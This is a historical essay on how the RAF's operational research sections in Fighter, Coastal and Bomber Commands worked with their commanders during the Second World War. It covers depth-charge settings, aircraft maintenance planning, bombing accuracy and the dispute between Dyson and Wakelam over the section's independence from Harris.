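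Douglas could have given the same order if the scientists had still belonged to a laboratory, as Dowding presumably could have in 1940. The formal reporting line probably mattered more for subjects that had little to do with radar. From early 1942 the section studied how the command used its ground crews. In July 1943 its recorders joined a squadron of Mosquito night fighters and noted every quarter of an hour what each maintenance man was doing. A radar laboratory would have found it hard to justify paying for that. But the section was also growing quickly, so the reporting line was not the only thing that let it take on new subjects.

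The section answered to the commander, but the command did not always take its advice. One example is Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a set carried in an aircraft that replied to radar signals so that stations could recognise the aircraft as friendly. In July 1941 the section checked aircraft that were known to be friendly and fitted with the Mark II version, and found that 73 per cent responded. The true rate was almost certainly lower. That December the section took part in trials of the Mark III and described the set's likely weaknesses in a memorandum to the command's Chief Signals Officer. The RAF introduced the Mark III anyway, and many of the predictions came true. The section meanwhile did what it could to make the system useful.

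### Routine statistics and the move to Garston

The section's closeness to the air staff also made it a convenient source of figures. In late 1940, as German night raids intensified, it began a nightly analysis of the command's defensive flights, counting sorties, attempted interceptions, radar detections, sightings and combats by type of enemy activity and state of the moon. The figures went to the Air Minister's scientific committee and the Prime Minister's committee on night air defence, so stopping the work would have disappointed powerful people.

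More regular work followed. The section produced a monthly summary of night operations over enemy territory until late 1944. It assessed many thousands of combat films, and for six months in 1943 it reported immediately on each night's operations by fighters that homed on the radar of German night fighters. Some of this work led to useful findings. By spring 1943, for example, the section had established that when few enemy aircraft were flying, British fighters hunting at night over enemy territory could not destroy them without radar.

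The statistical work left Fighter Command's section with a larger and less scientific staff. In 1943 only five of its 63 members held the two senior grades, though this was partly because the section had also supplied the heads of almost every section formed afterwards. It had avoided the same problem with other jobs. It had trained plotters and kept watch in the filter room when nobody else could, then handed both jobs to RAF personnel. But it kept the monthly summary for about three years before a records branch took it over.

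Answering to the commander gave the section little protection from such demands for figures, because they often came from his own staff. Coastal and Bomber Commands had the same reporting line but gave such work to separate staff, so the arrangement did not make the problem inevitable.

In 1940 the section's scientists worked beside the staff at Stanmore, though they formally belonged to a laboratory, and did some of their best work. Their work declined in 1943 when the section moved briefly to Garston, where they answered to the commander but were cut off from the people they advised. This suggests that working beside the staff mattered more to the quality of the section's research than the formal reporting line did. However, Larnder also left for Coastal Command that year, and other experienced members were moving to new sections, so although the move to Garston probably did harm, nobody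 can tell how much of the decline it caused.

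## What could Coastal Command's section do because it sat at headquarters?

Coastal Command's section formally reported to the commander-in-chief from the start. The Air Ministry describes it as closer to the operational branches of its headquarters than Fighter Command's section was. Its study of depth charges and its work on aircraft maintenance are good tests of what the section could do with both advantages. The 600-pound bomb, which the command chose without the section, is a harder test.

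### The section and its commanders

Sir Frederick Bowhill was commander-in-chief when Blackett arrived in March 1941. In *Despatch by ACM Sir Frederick W Bowhill on the air operations undertaken*, he described offensive operations as subsidiary to the command's main job of reconnaissance. Its aircraft could also do little harm to a submarine. In December 1939 a crew mistakenly hit the British submarine *Snapper* with a 100-pound bomb and broke four light bulbs, according to Baxter, a historian of wartime explosives. Bowhill pressed for better weapons. He left in June 1941, when the section was only just starting, so it is hard to judge how he would have treated its findings.

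His successor, Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, had been in charge of radio matters at the Air Ministry, and Baxter credits him with getting Blackett posted to the command. Air Marshal Sir John Slessor replaced Joubert in February 1943. The section had four heads. Blackett left for the Admiralty in January 1942 and was succeeded by the physicist E. J. Williams, then Larnder, then C. H. Waddington. One of Blackett's recruits, quoted by HistoryNet, counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight physiologists and biologists. By mid-1943 the section had four groups, covering U-boats, enemy shipping and weapons, flying and maintenance, and weather and navigation.

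The section's early analyses often contradicted RAF doctrine, and some also contradicted the laboratories. TRE had calculated that the range at which an aircraft's radar could detect a U-boat grew with the square root of the aircraft's height, so flying four times as high would double the range. Trials supported this, and the air staff's policy favoured flying high. The section examined ranges from real patrols and found that they grew much more slowly above 500 to 1,000 feet, while the clutter of echoes from the waves kept spreading. With the radar then in use, there was little point in searching from above 2,000 feet.

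TRE and the headquarters' own Signals Branch disputed this until the autumn of 1942. For later radar sets, the command used operational results to choose the height. In this case, it probably did help that the section reported to neither TRE nor the Signals Branch.

In other cases the section gets too much credit. HistoryNet says Blackett traced the low number of U-boat sightings to aircraft painted black for night bombing, and that the command then promptly repainted them white. But one of the command's groups had already asked in the spring of 1941 to paint its aircraft light blue underneath, and the Air Ministry says only that the section encouraged the experiments. Light reflected from the sea is about a twentieth as bright as an overcast sky, so even a white aircraft looks dark from below, and a black one looks even darker. By the end of 1941 the command's anti-submarine aircraft were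 white underneath and on the sides.

### From attack records to a 25-foot setting

A depth charge explodes at a chosen depth and doesn't have to touch the submarine. In the first two years of the war, crews usually dropped charges set for 100 to 150 feet. According to the Naval Submarine League, a U-boat had been under water for about 50 seconds, on average, when the aircraft arrived, and the setting came from an estimate of how deep the boat could dive in that time.

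The average was misleading, according to Lancaster University's account of the section's argument. A U-boat that has had time to go deep has also moved sideways, so the aircraft's crew no longer know where to aim. The old setting suited these boats, which crews were least likely to hit, and made the charge explode far beneath boats still on the surface, where crews could aim well.

Williams went through the records of attacks, which numbered 215 by Baxter's count. Two had definitely sunk a U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one, and 15 per cent had done some damage. Yet in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer.

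Suppose this means that a well-set charge was ten times as likely to sink a visible or newly submerged boat. Out of every 100 attacks, the 40 on such boats then have a weight of 400, and the other 60 have a weight of 60. About 87 per cent of the possible sinkings (400 out of 460) would therefore have been at or near the surface.

According to experiments, the 250-pound charge could reliably destroy a U-boat only within 15 to 20 feet. Set to explode at 100 feet, it could not sink anything shallower than about 80 feet, while a 25-foot setting would cover depths from roughly 5 to 45 feet. Williams proposed a setting of 25 feet or less, with the charges closer together. He expected this to raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 1 or 2 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent.

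According to Baxter, an Admiralty committee on anti-submarine warfare accepted the report in the summer of 1941 and changed the setting to 50 feet as a first step. According to the Air Ministry's account, though, nobody could make the charge explode at less than 100 feet at that time. In both accounts, the 25-foot setting came into use in the summer of 1942, after a suitable pistol, the device that sets off the charge, had been produced. The setting then became a routine order in Coastal Command's Tactical Instruction 41, which told crews to use the shallowest setting, 25 feet.

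Working at headquarters gave Williams the attack records and access to naval staff officers who knew submarine warfare. That can't fully explain why the depth setting changed, because the air staff already knew that surfaced boats mattered most. A paper of December 1939, apparently by analysts attached to an RAF armament group, had made the same point, but it did not change the setting. Williams had far more attacks to count and an Admiralty committee willing to act. His formal line to the commander-in-chief, Joubert, seems to have mattered less here, because Joubert could not order the use of a pistol that did not exist.

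### How much of the gain came from the depth setting?

Blackett later described the results as spectacular and credited them to a small change in tactics. He recalled that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive, when the British had only changed the depth setting from 100 feet to 25. Baxter objects that the prisoners were right. Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and the explosive RDX, had replaced the old filling and was about 50 per cent more powerful under water. The first Torpex charges arrived in about April 1942 and the new pistol in July, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

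The recorded rates do not support the more dramatic version of Blackett's story. The table combines figures from Baxter and the Air Ministry, and these figures do not all cover the same attacks.

| Period | Share of attacks that sank a U-boat | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-1941 | about 1% | all |
| 1941 | 2–3% | on visible U-boats |
| Summer 1942 | 6% | Joubert's figure |
| End of 1942 | 7% | all |
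| July–October 1943 | 30% | on visible U-boats |
| 1944 | about 40% | on visible U-boats |

At the end of 1942, with both improvements in service, the rate was still below the low end of Williams's forecast. Most of the rise came later, as crews aimed better, trained harder and changed the spacing of their charges. In 1943 Admiral Karl Dönitz also ordered his U-boats to stay on the surface and fight, which exposed them to more attacks of the kind Williams thought most promising.

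Joubert thought the new setting had probably done at least as much as Torpex. Dividing the credit is not very useful, because they depended on each other. The section estimated that a 20 per cent increase in lethal radius would raise the chance of a kill by about 75 per cent, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius (1.2³ is about 1.73). But without the shallow setting, the stronger filling would have been of little use against surfaced boats, the best targets, because a charge set for 100 feet would still have exploded harmlessly beneath them with a lethal radius of 24 feet instead of 20.

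### Joubert's campaign for Torpex

Joubert's request for RDX shows more clearly what a commander could do for his scientists. The section pressed him to get the explosive, and in September 1941 he asked the Air Ministry for a supply. Within a week the ministry offered a weaker explosive instead. Joubert replied that his depth charges were so feeble that kills were "practically unobtainable". RDX was hard to get because it was scarce and Bomber Command wanted it too.

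Joubert also wrote to Patrick Huskinson, the director of armament development at MAP. Huskinson questioned the claim that Torpex was 50 per cent better. He said that the usual figure was 35 per cent and that all the figures were based on a few small tests. Joubert passed this reply to Blackett at the Admiralty. Blackett called it misleading and suspected that Huskinson was, perhaps unconsciously, playing down Torpex to protect the supply of RDX for bombs. Joubert used Blackett's comments in his next letter.

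Blackett was hardly neutral himself, because he was an outspoken critic of the bombing of Germany. He had also left Joubert's command, so Joubert was relying on personal trust when he asked for Blackett's opinion. The section's formal reporting line also mattered, because it gave the scientists a senior officer who could write to ministries as the user of the weapon and had reason to keep writing after the ministries refused.

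Even so, Joubert did not control the supply of Torpex. His support got the section's request a serious hearing, but filling it required an ally in another department. The Admiralty first spared enough for 260 charges a month, roughly what the command used. By June 1942 the command was receiving 600 a month. A later allocation gave the Navy 210 of the 260 tons of RDX produced each month, which allowed the Admiralty to promise 3,000. Captain George Creasy, the Admiralty's director of anti-submarine warfare, had argued for much of this.

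### Planned flying and maintenance

The command was also short of aircraft, so it asked the section how to get more flying out of those it had. Williams began the work in 1942, and Cecil Gordon, a biologist, supervised it. Rosenhead (1989), in *Operational Research at the Crossroads*, calls the resulting study a classic.

Gordon's group recorded the hours each aircraft spent flying and under maintenance, and the days it spent waiting for parts or standing ready but unused. A report of November 1942 argued that maintenance work rises with hours flown. A squadron that flies 1,752 hours a month needs about twice as much technical work as one that flies 876, even if both have 20 aircraft. But the RAF was using the number of aircraft to decide how many men a squadron needed.

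The report also questioned the value of keeping as many aircraft as possible ready to fly. A squadron could have every aircraft ready by never flying, so a high proportion of serviceable aircraft may mean the mechanics have too little to do. The section wanted each squadron to settle its flying plan first and then fit maintenance to it.

The command let the section test this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers. The section drew up the flying plan. The squadron sent out routine patrols whenever the weather allowed and gradually added sorties until one aircraft was always waiting for mechanics, a sign that the maintenance organisation was fully occupied. An observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The section also recorded the men's work, because one overworked trade could hold up an aircraft while other trades stood idle.

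In three of the five months of the trial, the squadron flew 61 per cent more per aircraft than its own previous maximum, and 79 per cent more than the best average of any squadron over a single period. According to HistoryNet, the method doubled each aircraft's monthly flying hours, but the Air Ministry's figures for this trial are lower, and they leave out the two weaker months. One squadron under close observation may also have tried unusually hard. Still, the maintenance organisation had hardly changed, so better planning of the flying plausibly explains much of the gain.

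The reporting line helped most clearly when a biologist set a squadron's flying plan for five months. Flying programmes, maintenance and the number of men in each trade were separate responsibilities, so somebody with authority over the whole squadron had to allow it. A laboratory that designed radar had no authority to rearrange them, and even the head of one headquarters branch might have struggled. The section then helped design the staff procedures for introducing the system across the command.

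Gordon's results can't have owed much to charm. HistoryNet quotes T. E. Easterfield, who worked on the study, saying that Gordon combined "a brilliant mind" with "an abrasive personality". One officer called Gordon marvellously efficient but no gentleman. Easterfield met a base commander who asked what the hell scientists could find to do. Gordon could annoy people at the stations and still get results, presumably because headquarters supported him and the extra flying was easy to count.

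Slessor found the timing of the new system awkward because, according to Weapons and Warfare, the command was also having to modify some of its four-engined aircraft for very long flights. But the RAF went on to teach the method. The course notes *Officers advanced school* tell officers to seek the most flying hours per aircraft and per servicing man, and use anti-submarine patrols as an example of a task that is hard to forecast. In 1944 the Air Ministry extended the work to Flying Training Command, with ten scientists. At Transport Command, technical officers welcomed similar studies, but some senior officers feared that an advisory section was overreaching.

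### The 600-pound bomb

Joubert was much less receptive when a problem seemed to lie with his crews. Early in 1942, before the Torpex charges reached his squadrons, he asked for a larger anti-submarine weapon that aircraft could drop from as high as 5,000 feet. This became the 600-pound bomb. After the first months with Torpex, he told the Admiralty that the 250-pound charge was "most unsatisfactory". He and the air staff doubted that its lethal radius was close to the 19 feet the section claimed.

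The section thought the main problem was poor aim. Crews believed they usually dropped their charges within about 20 yards of the right place along the line of flight, and Joubert and the air staff accepted this. Baxter suggests that blaming the crews would have reflected badly on Joubert's own command, though he may have sincerely believed their figure. If it was right, a near miss that left a U-boat afloat was evidence for a bigger bomb, but if crews were missing by much more, a bigger explosion might not help either. The scientists preferred a larger number of small bombs, which would put more explosions along the same stretch of sea.

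The section settled the question of accuracy with photographs taken during attacks. To make measurement easier, the command fitted some aircraft with a camera that used a mirror to photograph sideways. The section measured where each stick of charges (the line dropped in one run) had fallen. Typical errors were 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight, larger than even the section had estimated. The centres of the sticks also clustered about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because crews had instructions to aim ahead of a moving U-boat and were aiming too far ahead.

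The photographs also led the section to change its advice on spacing. Williams had wanted the charges closer together in 1941, but by early 1943 the section was recommending that crews increase the spacing from 36 feet to 100. A stick of six charges at the old spacing was 180 feet long, so if its centre fell 60 yards from the U-boat, the nearest charge was still about 90 feet away. At the new spacing the stick would be 500 feet long and, with the same error, would extend past the boat. The wider gaps made some well-aimed attacks less deadly, but the section calculated that sinkings would rise from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. The command accepted the proposal in March 1943, soon after Slessor took over, and issued the section's report as a tactical memorandum.

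The decision to develop the 600-pound bomb was made at the meeting no analyst attended. Baxter cites the historian Christina Goulter, who says that Joubert "came close to sinking" his command's anti-submarine effort by promoting the bomb over the depth charge. The Air Ministry also called the decision almost certainly a mistake, but Waddington, who later ran the section, used the same words, so this may be the opinion of the side that lost the argument. The bomb had some support outside the air staff. Creasy's successor at the Admiralty expected it to be a good weapon once aiming improved.

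The 600-pound bomb's record suggests that Coastal Command gained little from it. By the end of the war, the command had dropped 97 of the bombs in 28 attacks, compared with 5,790 Torpex depth charges in 1,170 attacks. The bomb accounted for one U-boat in 1943. Crews used it too rarely for these figures to establish how good it was, but they show that the depth charge remained the command's main weapon. When aircraft losses rose in the summer of 1943, critics wanted to use the bomb to attack from a safer height. Slessor refused, and aircraft continued to sink U-boats with depth charges.

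An invitation to the meeting would have let the scientists make their case, but it might not have changed the outcome, because Joubert himself was the bomb's leading advocate. The section's right to approach the commander was of limited use when the commander disagreed with it. The section needed a measurement that Joubert's staff could not easily dismiss, and the photographs provided it too late.

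In 1944 the staff adjusted a plan after the section objected to it. To protect the Normandy landings, the staff had proposed constant patrols over a narrow strip between Ireland and Brittany to keep U-boats from getting through. The scientists pointed out that bad weather would open gaps in the patrols and suggested covering a deeper area. The command kept its strip and added patrols behind it.

### Slessor and "strategy by slide rule"

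Slessor's disagreement with the scientists was about strategy. U-boats had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic from French ports, and Williams had worked out a way to estimate what patrols there could achieve. He wrote the expected number of sightings as

sightings = U-boats on the surface per square mile × aircraft speed × hours flown × effective search width.

Suppose there is one surfaced U-boat for every 5,000 square miles, and aircraft fly at 120 miles an hour for a total of 500 hours. If each aircraft searches a strip effectively two miles wide, they cover 120,000 square miles and should make 24 sightings. If they make only 12, the effective width has probably halved, perhaps because the U-boats have a new radar warning receiver. The method worked better in the Bay than elsewhere because naval intelligence could sometimes estimate the density of U-boats there to within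 about 20 per cent.

Williams concluded that a properly equipped force could make the Bay patrols decisive. This conclusion suited the headquarters, which already believed in the patrols and faced powerful opponents who wanted the aircraft for bombing Germany. As with Dowding's loss calculations in 1940, the scientists were supplying evidence for their commander's side of an argument over resources.

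Yet Slessor did not accept the numbers as a guide to how many aircraft he needed. In his memoirs, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, he recalled opposing Williams's plan before the government's anti-U-boat committee. He objected to "strategy by slide rule" and argued that leadership, morale, courage and skill could not be put into a formula. In March 1943 he decided to strengthen the Bay patrols, but without taking aircraft from the convoys or Bomber Command. His command adopted the section's new depth-charge spacing that same month, so he was evidently willing to use its calculations on a narrower tactical question.

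Between May and the first week of August 1943, aircraft sank 28 U-boats in the Bay and damaged 22. The Air Ministry says these results fully justified the section's support for the patrols. The claim that the Bay would be decisive is harder to defend, because night searches never became as efficient as the section had predicted, and Dönitz had already withdrawn his U-boats from the North Atlantic by the end of May, after heavy losses in the convoy battles.

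## Did the arrangement work in Bomber Command, where the commander's own policy was in question?

Coastal Command's scientists and commanders argued about weapons and aircraft numbers, but they agreed that the command should be sinking U-boats. At Bomber Command, the main aim was open to doubt. Air Chief Marshal Sir Arthur Harris took over in February 1942. He had devoted his career to the idea that bombing could defeat Germany without an army, according to *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006), a memoir by a physicist who joined the command's operational research section at 19.

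Harris inherited the section from Air Marshal Sir Richard Peirse, who had asked for it in August 1941. Its reporting line followed the precedent Sholto Douglas had set at Fighter Command. Its head, Basil Dickins, had direct access to Harris but normally answered to Sir Robert Saundby, who was Senior Air Staff Officer and then Deputy Commander-in-Chief.

Peirse wanted the section to help the command increase

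bombs on the target / aircraft lost.

The scientists could raise this ratio by helping crews hit the target more often or by helping more of them get home, but trying to raise it gave them no reason to ask whether the target was worth bombing.

### The Butt Report

Civilian scientists had been studying Bomber Command's operations for a year before the section existed. A. E. Woodward-Nutt of MAP began examining bomber losses in June 1940, and Dickins wrote monthly reports on German night tactics from that August. But the count that showed how badly crews were missing their targets came from outside the command.

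Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged for D. M. Butt of the War Cabinet secretariat to check crews' claims against about 650 photographs they had taken while bombing between 2 June and 25 July 1941. Butt found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so even that third included some very poor bombing.

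The Air Ministry's summary of the result is that only about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. Both figures appear to be right, because Butt's one in three covered all targets, while the proportion over Germany was one in four. It was two in three over French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr. The overall figure fits those for Germany and the French ports if about a fifth of the attacks were on the ports.

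All these figures leave out crews who did not claim to have attacked. Gordon, in a review of the book *The Science of Bombing*, reports that about two-thirds of crews made the claim. On that basis, only about 22 per cent of all the aircraft sent out came within five miles of the target.

Bomber Command's own staff had already concluded in April 1940 that the average crew could not be relied on to find a target at night except in the very best visibility (Wakelam 2011, *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*). Even so, according to Gordon, many senior officers rejected Butt's report outright. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, took it seriously, and on 11 September he recommended to Churchill that Bomber Command have an operational research section. Butt's report had circulated on 18 August, so it may or may not have prompted Peirse's own request that month.

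This is good evidence that somebody outside a command should be able to examine its records, but weaker evidence about the section, which did not yet exist. Soon after it started work, the section produced unwelcome figures of its own, such as those from the navigators' logs. By then the head of the RAF had accepted that there was a problem, so the scientists took less of a risk in describing it.

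### Gee and Oboe

When the section compared bombing before and after Gee, the radio navigation aid, was introduced, it found the largest gain at the nearest targets. For France and the Low Countries, the share of dispatched aircraft that attacked the target area rose by 21 percentage points, from 42 to 63 per cent, compared with 11 points for German coastal towns and 6 for inland German targets outside the Ruhr. The nearer targets were generally within Gee's range of about 300 miles, so crews could use it to find the target as well as to navigate there. The gain was largest where Gee could help most, which makes it more likely that Gee caused part of it.

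In late 1941, before Gee entered service, the section proposed that several aircraft drop flares together when their Gee sets showed they had reached the target. Each reading could be several miles out, but the scientists hoped the target would lie near the middle of the pattern of flares. Air Commodore T. M. Williams, the Deputy Senior Air Staff Officer, called the proposal the first detailed paper he had seen on the operational use of Gee. The best crews of one group tested the idea over the Isle of Man.

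Bomber Command then adopted a technique in which the leading aircraft dropped flares, the next wave dropped incendiaries, and the rest bombed the fires. The bombs fell closer together, but the leaders were often in the wrong place, so Bomber Command, in Gordon's words, "became very good at missing the target". The section discovered the problem through further analysis.

Oboe, a radar system developed by TRE, was the answer for targets within range. One ground station kept an aircraft on a set track, while another measured its progress and signalled when to release its bombs. Each pair of stations could control only one aircraft at a time, so Oboe seemed suited to small targets such as battleships. Dickins suggested using a few Oboe aircraft to mark a target for the whole force. The air staff backed him at once, and Oboe's development received the highest priority.

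In March 1943 the command used Oboe marking in a very successful attack on Essen. The section estimated that Oboe raids in the first half of that year were at least three times as effective as raids led by the Pathfinder Force, the command's specialist target-finding crews, before those crews had Oboe. The section was judging its own idea, and crews were also gaining experience, but the Air Ministry reports that a few of these raids did many times the damage that numerous earlier raids had done.

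The section also persuaded the command to fly its bombers closer together. A German ground controller could guide only so many fighters at once, so a tight stream of bombers gave him fewer chances to intercept than aircraft arriving one by one. Crews worried about collisions, and before the first raid by 1,000 bombers, on Cologne in May 1942, Harris asked the section how many to expect. It estimated no more than one collision an hour, and the raid lost one aircraft to a collision.

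Dyson later checked the danger of collision using seven non-fatal collisions between heavy bombers over Germany. Over England, there had been three fatal collisions for every non-fatal one. Assuming the same ratio over Germany, he estimated 21 fatal collisions, or 42 lost aircraft, in 60,000 sorties. This was a loss rate of 0.07 per cent, compared with a usual total of about 5 per cent. The result supported what the command was already telling its crews, but that is no reason to doubt it. The section's later reports put the loss from collisions at no more than 0.25 per cent, still far below the danger from fighters.

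### Dyson's charge and Wakelam's reply

Dyson nevertheless thinks the section failed at its most important job. He writes that Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice" and never raised serious questions about his tactics or strategy. He was harsher in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, where he called Dickins spineless and said Dickins never told Harris anything Harris did not want to hear.

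Dyson's explanation is that Dickins's career depended on pleasing Harris, the man he was supposed to criticise. Blackett was a world-famous scientist with an academic post to return to, so he could threaten to resign. He had also been a naval officer, which earned him the respect of the admirals he advised. Dickins was a career civil servant with neither advantage.

This is plausible, but MAP employed the section's scientists, so Harris did not directly control Dickins's pay or grade. If Dyson is right, having a separate employer gave Dickins little protection. A ministry might well have thought less of an adviser whose commander asked for a replacement.

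Wakelam, a historian and former Canadian air force officer, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His thesis, *Operational research in RAF Bomber Command, 1941-1945 (Britain)* (2006), argues that Harris and his senior officers relied on the section's advice in many important decisions. His later article follows several reports through the headquarters files. In July 1942, for example, the section reviewed 12 attacks on Essen and argued that less determined crews tended to turn away when an attack began badly. It recommended that crews practise more with Gee and that selected crews drop markers. The chief navigation officer praised the remarks about morale, the head of operations agreed that existing methods had failed, and Harris ordered the paper sent to the groups.

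Such exchanges show that Dyson is wrong to say the section gave only information. The section advised marking targets with Oboe and flying in a tighter stream, and Harris took the advice. Dyson was also a junior statistician who arrived in July 1943, and he does not claim to have attended Dickins's meetings with Harris.

Wakelam's evidence is weak in a different way, because an important source on Dickins's frankness is Dickins himself, who was accused of being too timid. Wakelam cites Dickins's postwar account for the claim that Harris welcomed frank opinions, even unrequested ones. Gordon complains that Wakelam's book relies on the same document for 21 of the first 30 footnotes in one chapter.

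Wakelam's method also tends to find cooperation. According to Gordon, Wakelam looks for cases where the commander or his staff defined a problem and passed it to the section, which investigated and made recommendations that they accepted. This is a reasonable way to show influence, but it cannot reveal a proposal that the head of the section decided not to make.

### Experience and gun turrets

One of Dyson's examples is such a proposal. He and his immediate superior, Reuben Smeed, who ran the section's work on losses, thought the command should remove two gun turrets from each heavy bomber, which would reduce the crew from seven to five. Dyson expected the lighter, smoother aircraft to fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. He says Dickins never had the courage to press the case with Harris.

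The argument rested partly on a study of whether experienced crews were more likely to survive. The command told its crews that they were, and many crews took comfort from it. For each raid and type of aircraft, Dyson calculated

expected losses of experienced crews = aircraft lost × share of crews who were experienced.

If 40 of the 100 Lancasters on a raid had experienced crews and five of the 100 were lost, he would expect two of the five to have experienced crews. He then added up the differences between actual and expected losses over many raids. He compared crews only with others on the same raid in the same type of aircraft, so a dangerous target could not distort the result.

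This method could have detected a fairly small benefit from experience. Suppose that half the crews on every raid were experienced and that experience cut their loss rate by a fifth. They would account for 44 per cent of the losses instead of 50 per cent. After about 325 losses, that gap would be twice the typical variation from luck. Bomber Command lost 492 bombers in the attacks on Berlin alone in the winter of 1943–44, according to Dyson. He found no benefit from experience and concluded that crews were dying in attacks they had no chance to see or resist. Gunners could do little against such attacks.

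Dyson says the command never accepted this result. But the section had earlier told the command the opposite. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, it studied pilots who had gone missing. Those with fewer than three introductory trips, as second pilot or on easier operations, had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight. The command then gave all Halifax pilots more preparation, and later reports again named inexperience as the main contributor to losses.

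The 1942 comparison is weaker than Dyson's because it included only pilots who had gone missing, and so left out any who had little preparation but survived. But Dyson gives no figures for his own result, and he was writing more than 60 years later. The two findings could also both be correct, if German methods had changed in the meantime. By Dyson's time, German fighters were using upward-firing guns to attack from beneath, where bomber crews could not see them. Dyson calls not discovering these guns in time the section's greatest failure, and he blames himself and the section for not following up his result. This was a failure of analysis rather than an example of Dickins withholding a finding.

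The turrets are a better test of Dickins's independence. At a loss rate of 5 per cent, Bomber Command would lose 50 bombers in 1,000 sorties. These would carry 350 men with crews of seven, or 250 with crews of five, without the two turrets. The loss rate would have to reach 7 per cent before the smaller crews lost as many men. The turrets therefore had to save at least two bombers in every 100 sorties to avoid increasing the number of men lost.

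The command's measure, bombs on target per aircraft lost, does not count this saving, because losing an aircraft with five men aboard counts the same as losing one with seven. In *La recherche opérationnelle au Bomber Command pendant la Seconde Guerre mondiale*, a thesis on the section's reports, Bissonnette (2015) notes that the section usually counted lost aircraft rather than lost men. He also found that it weighed armour and ammunition against the bombs an aircraft could carry in their place.

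None of this proves that removing the turrets was a good idea. German pilots might have attacked more boldly once they learned that the bombers had fewer guns, and no study of armed bombers could show how much that would matter. A few squadrons could have tried flying without the turrets, but only with Harris's permission.

The section could also address some questions about guns. It recommended cutting the ammunition for rear turrets to 3,000 rounds, although there was room for 10,000, because 2,000 were enough for 99 per cent of combats. It also warned that gunners in one group were making matters worse by firing first, sometimes at other British bombers. Neither finding called for removing gunners, as Dyson's proposal did. By his account, that proposal went no further than Dickins, though he adds that Harris might have listened.

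Another of Dyson's complaints fits the charge of timidity less well. In *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson recalls a colleague's hopeless struggle to get bombers' escape hatches enlarged. But the section did report the problem. It found that only 11 per cent of missing Lancaster crew members survived as prisoners, compared with 29 per cent for the Halifax, and suggested adding a rear floor hatch to the Lancaster.

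Harris's support might not have been enough to get the hatches changed, because he did not control production. In April 1943 his command demanded that all four-engined bombers carry nitrogen to prevent fuel-tank explosions, a danger the section had been studying. The first aircraft with the system flew on operations a year later, had defects, and went out of service again. Coastal Command's commander had likewise backed his scientists over Torpex without controlling production.

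### The tactics of early 1944

The files and the official history give different impressions of how readily Harris changed his tactics. By early 1944 German night fighters were finding and following the long stream of bombers. In February Dickins sent Saundby a study recommending changes, and a committee endorsed it. Harris replied on 25 February that he agreed and that his staff had already had most of the ideas in mind. The new instructions went to the groups on 22 March. Wakelam presents this as a commander acting promptly on scientific advice.

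According to the Air Ministry, however, the section had long worried about the repetitive pattern of attacks. It had proposed splitting the bombers into smaller forces or sending them by widely separated routes, with more diversions. Headquarters saw the value of this but did not want to change until it was sure that the old tactics no longer worked. Harris ordered the change only after several bad losses.

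Even then, he did not apply it consistently. On 24 March the command lost 72 of 791 bombers in a raid on Berlin. On 30 March it sent 795 to Nuremberg on a long straight route, without diversions, and lost 95. At the usual loss rate of 5 per cent, the command would have lost about 40 on the Nuremberg raid. Wakelam himself says that following the scientists' recommendations might have saved many of these crews.

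The section was partly responsible for the delay. Its nightly maps showed the bombers' routes but not the movements of the German fighter units, although it had this information from intercepted radio traffic. The Air Ministry thinks that plotting both together would probably have revealed the cause of the losses sooner. Loss rates fell after the spring, but the command was also flying fewer deep raids into Germany, so the new tactics account for only part of the drop.

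This episode contradicts Dyson's claim that Dickins never raised serious questions about tactics. It also shows that Harris could agree with the section and still continue the raids it had warned against. Direct access to Harris helped the scientists put their case, but he decided how many losses were enough to prove it.

### Figures for the railway raids

In the winter of 1943–44 Harris was resisting a request to use his bombers against French railways before the Normandy landings. On 31 December he asked Saundby to assess what the command could do, and told him what to emphasise. Harris wrote that precise attacks by heavy bombers were generally ineffective, that large towns were the best targets, and that railways were, as a general rule, "an entirely unprofitable target".

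The section's figures then supported Harris's case. The section estimated that destroying a 50-acre railway yard would take 110 sorties using Oboe, or well over 1,000 using H2S, an airborne radar that gave a rough picture of the ground. Solly Zuckerman, the scientist advising the invasion air forces, challenged Harris's view.

The raids went ahead, and the section studied the results at 11 yards. The command had needed 1.72 times the weight of bombs that the section originally estimated, and four of the yards still needed further attacks on important buildings. Wakelam thinks this confirms that Harris was right to doubt his crews' precision. But the other seven yards needed no such attacks, which is a good result for targets that had been called "unprofitable". The Air Ministry calls the attacks on French and Belgian transport targets highly successful.

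The section does not seem to have adjusted its planning figures to suit Harris. Its estimates for these raids were too optimistic, and a pessimistic error would have helped him more. The problem was that he had chosen his conclusion before asking for the assessment. Accurate figures on how hard it was to hit a railway yard could support his case for bombing towns, even though they did not show that bombing towns would do more to help the invasion.

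### Whether to bomb cities

Most of the dispute between Dyson and Wakelam comes from this difference between how to bomb and what to bomb. Wakelam's examples concern navigation, marking, training and tactics, whereas Dyson says in his interview that the command needed someone to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody ever did.

According to the Air Ministry, Bomber Command's Operational Research Section did not attempt to study which kinds of target to attack, and another department assessed the effects of bombing on the German economy. The section's post-war account, Dickins's *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, has 21 chapters on subjects such as accuracy, training, tactics and losses. None of the chapter titles mentions the choice between cities and other targets.

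The policy was also partly the Air Ministry's. Its directive to concentrate on the morale of the German population, particularly industrial workers, dates from the month Harris arrived. He became the policy's most stubborn defender, but even if Dickins had persuaded him to abandon it, he could not have done so on his own authority.

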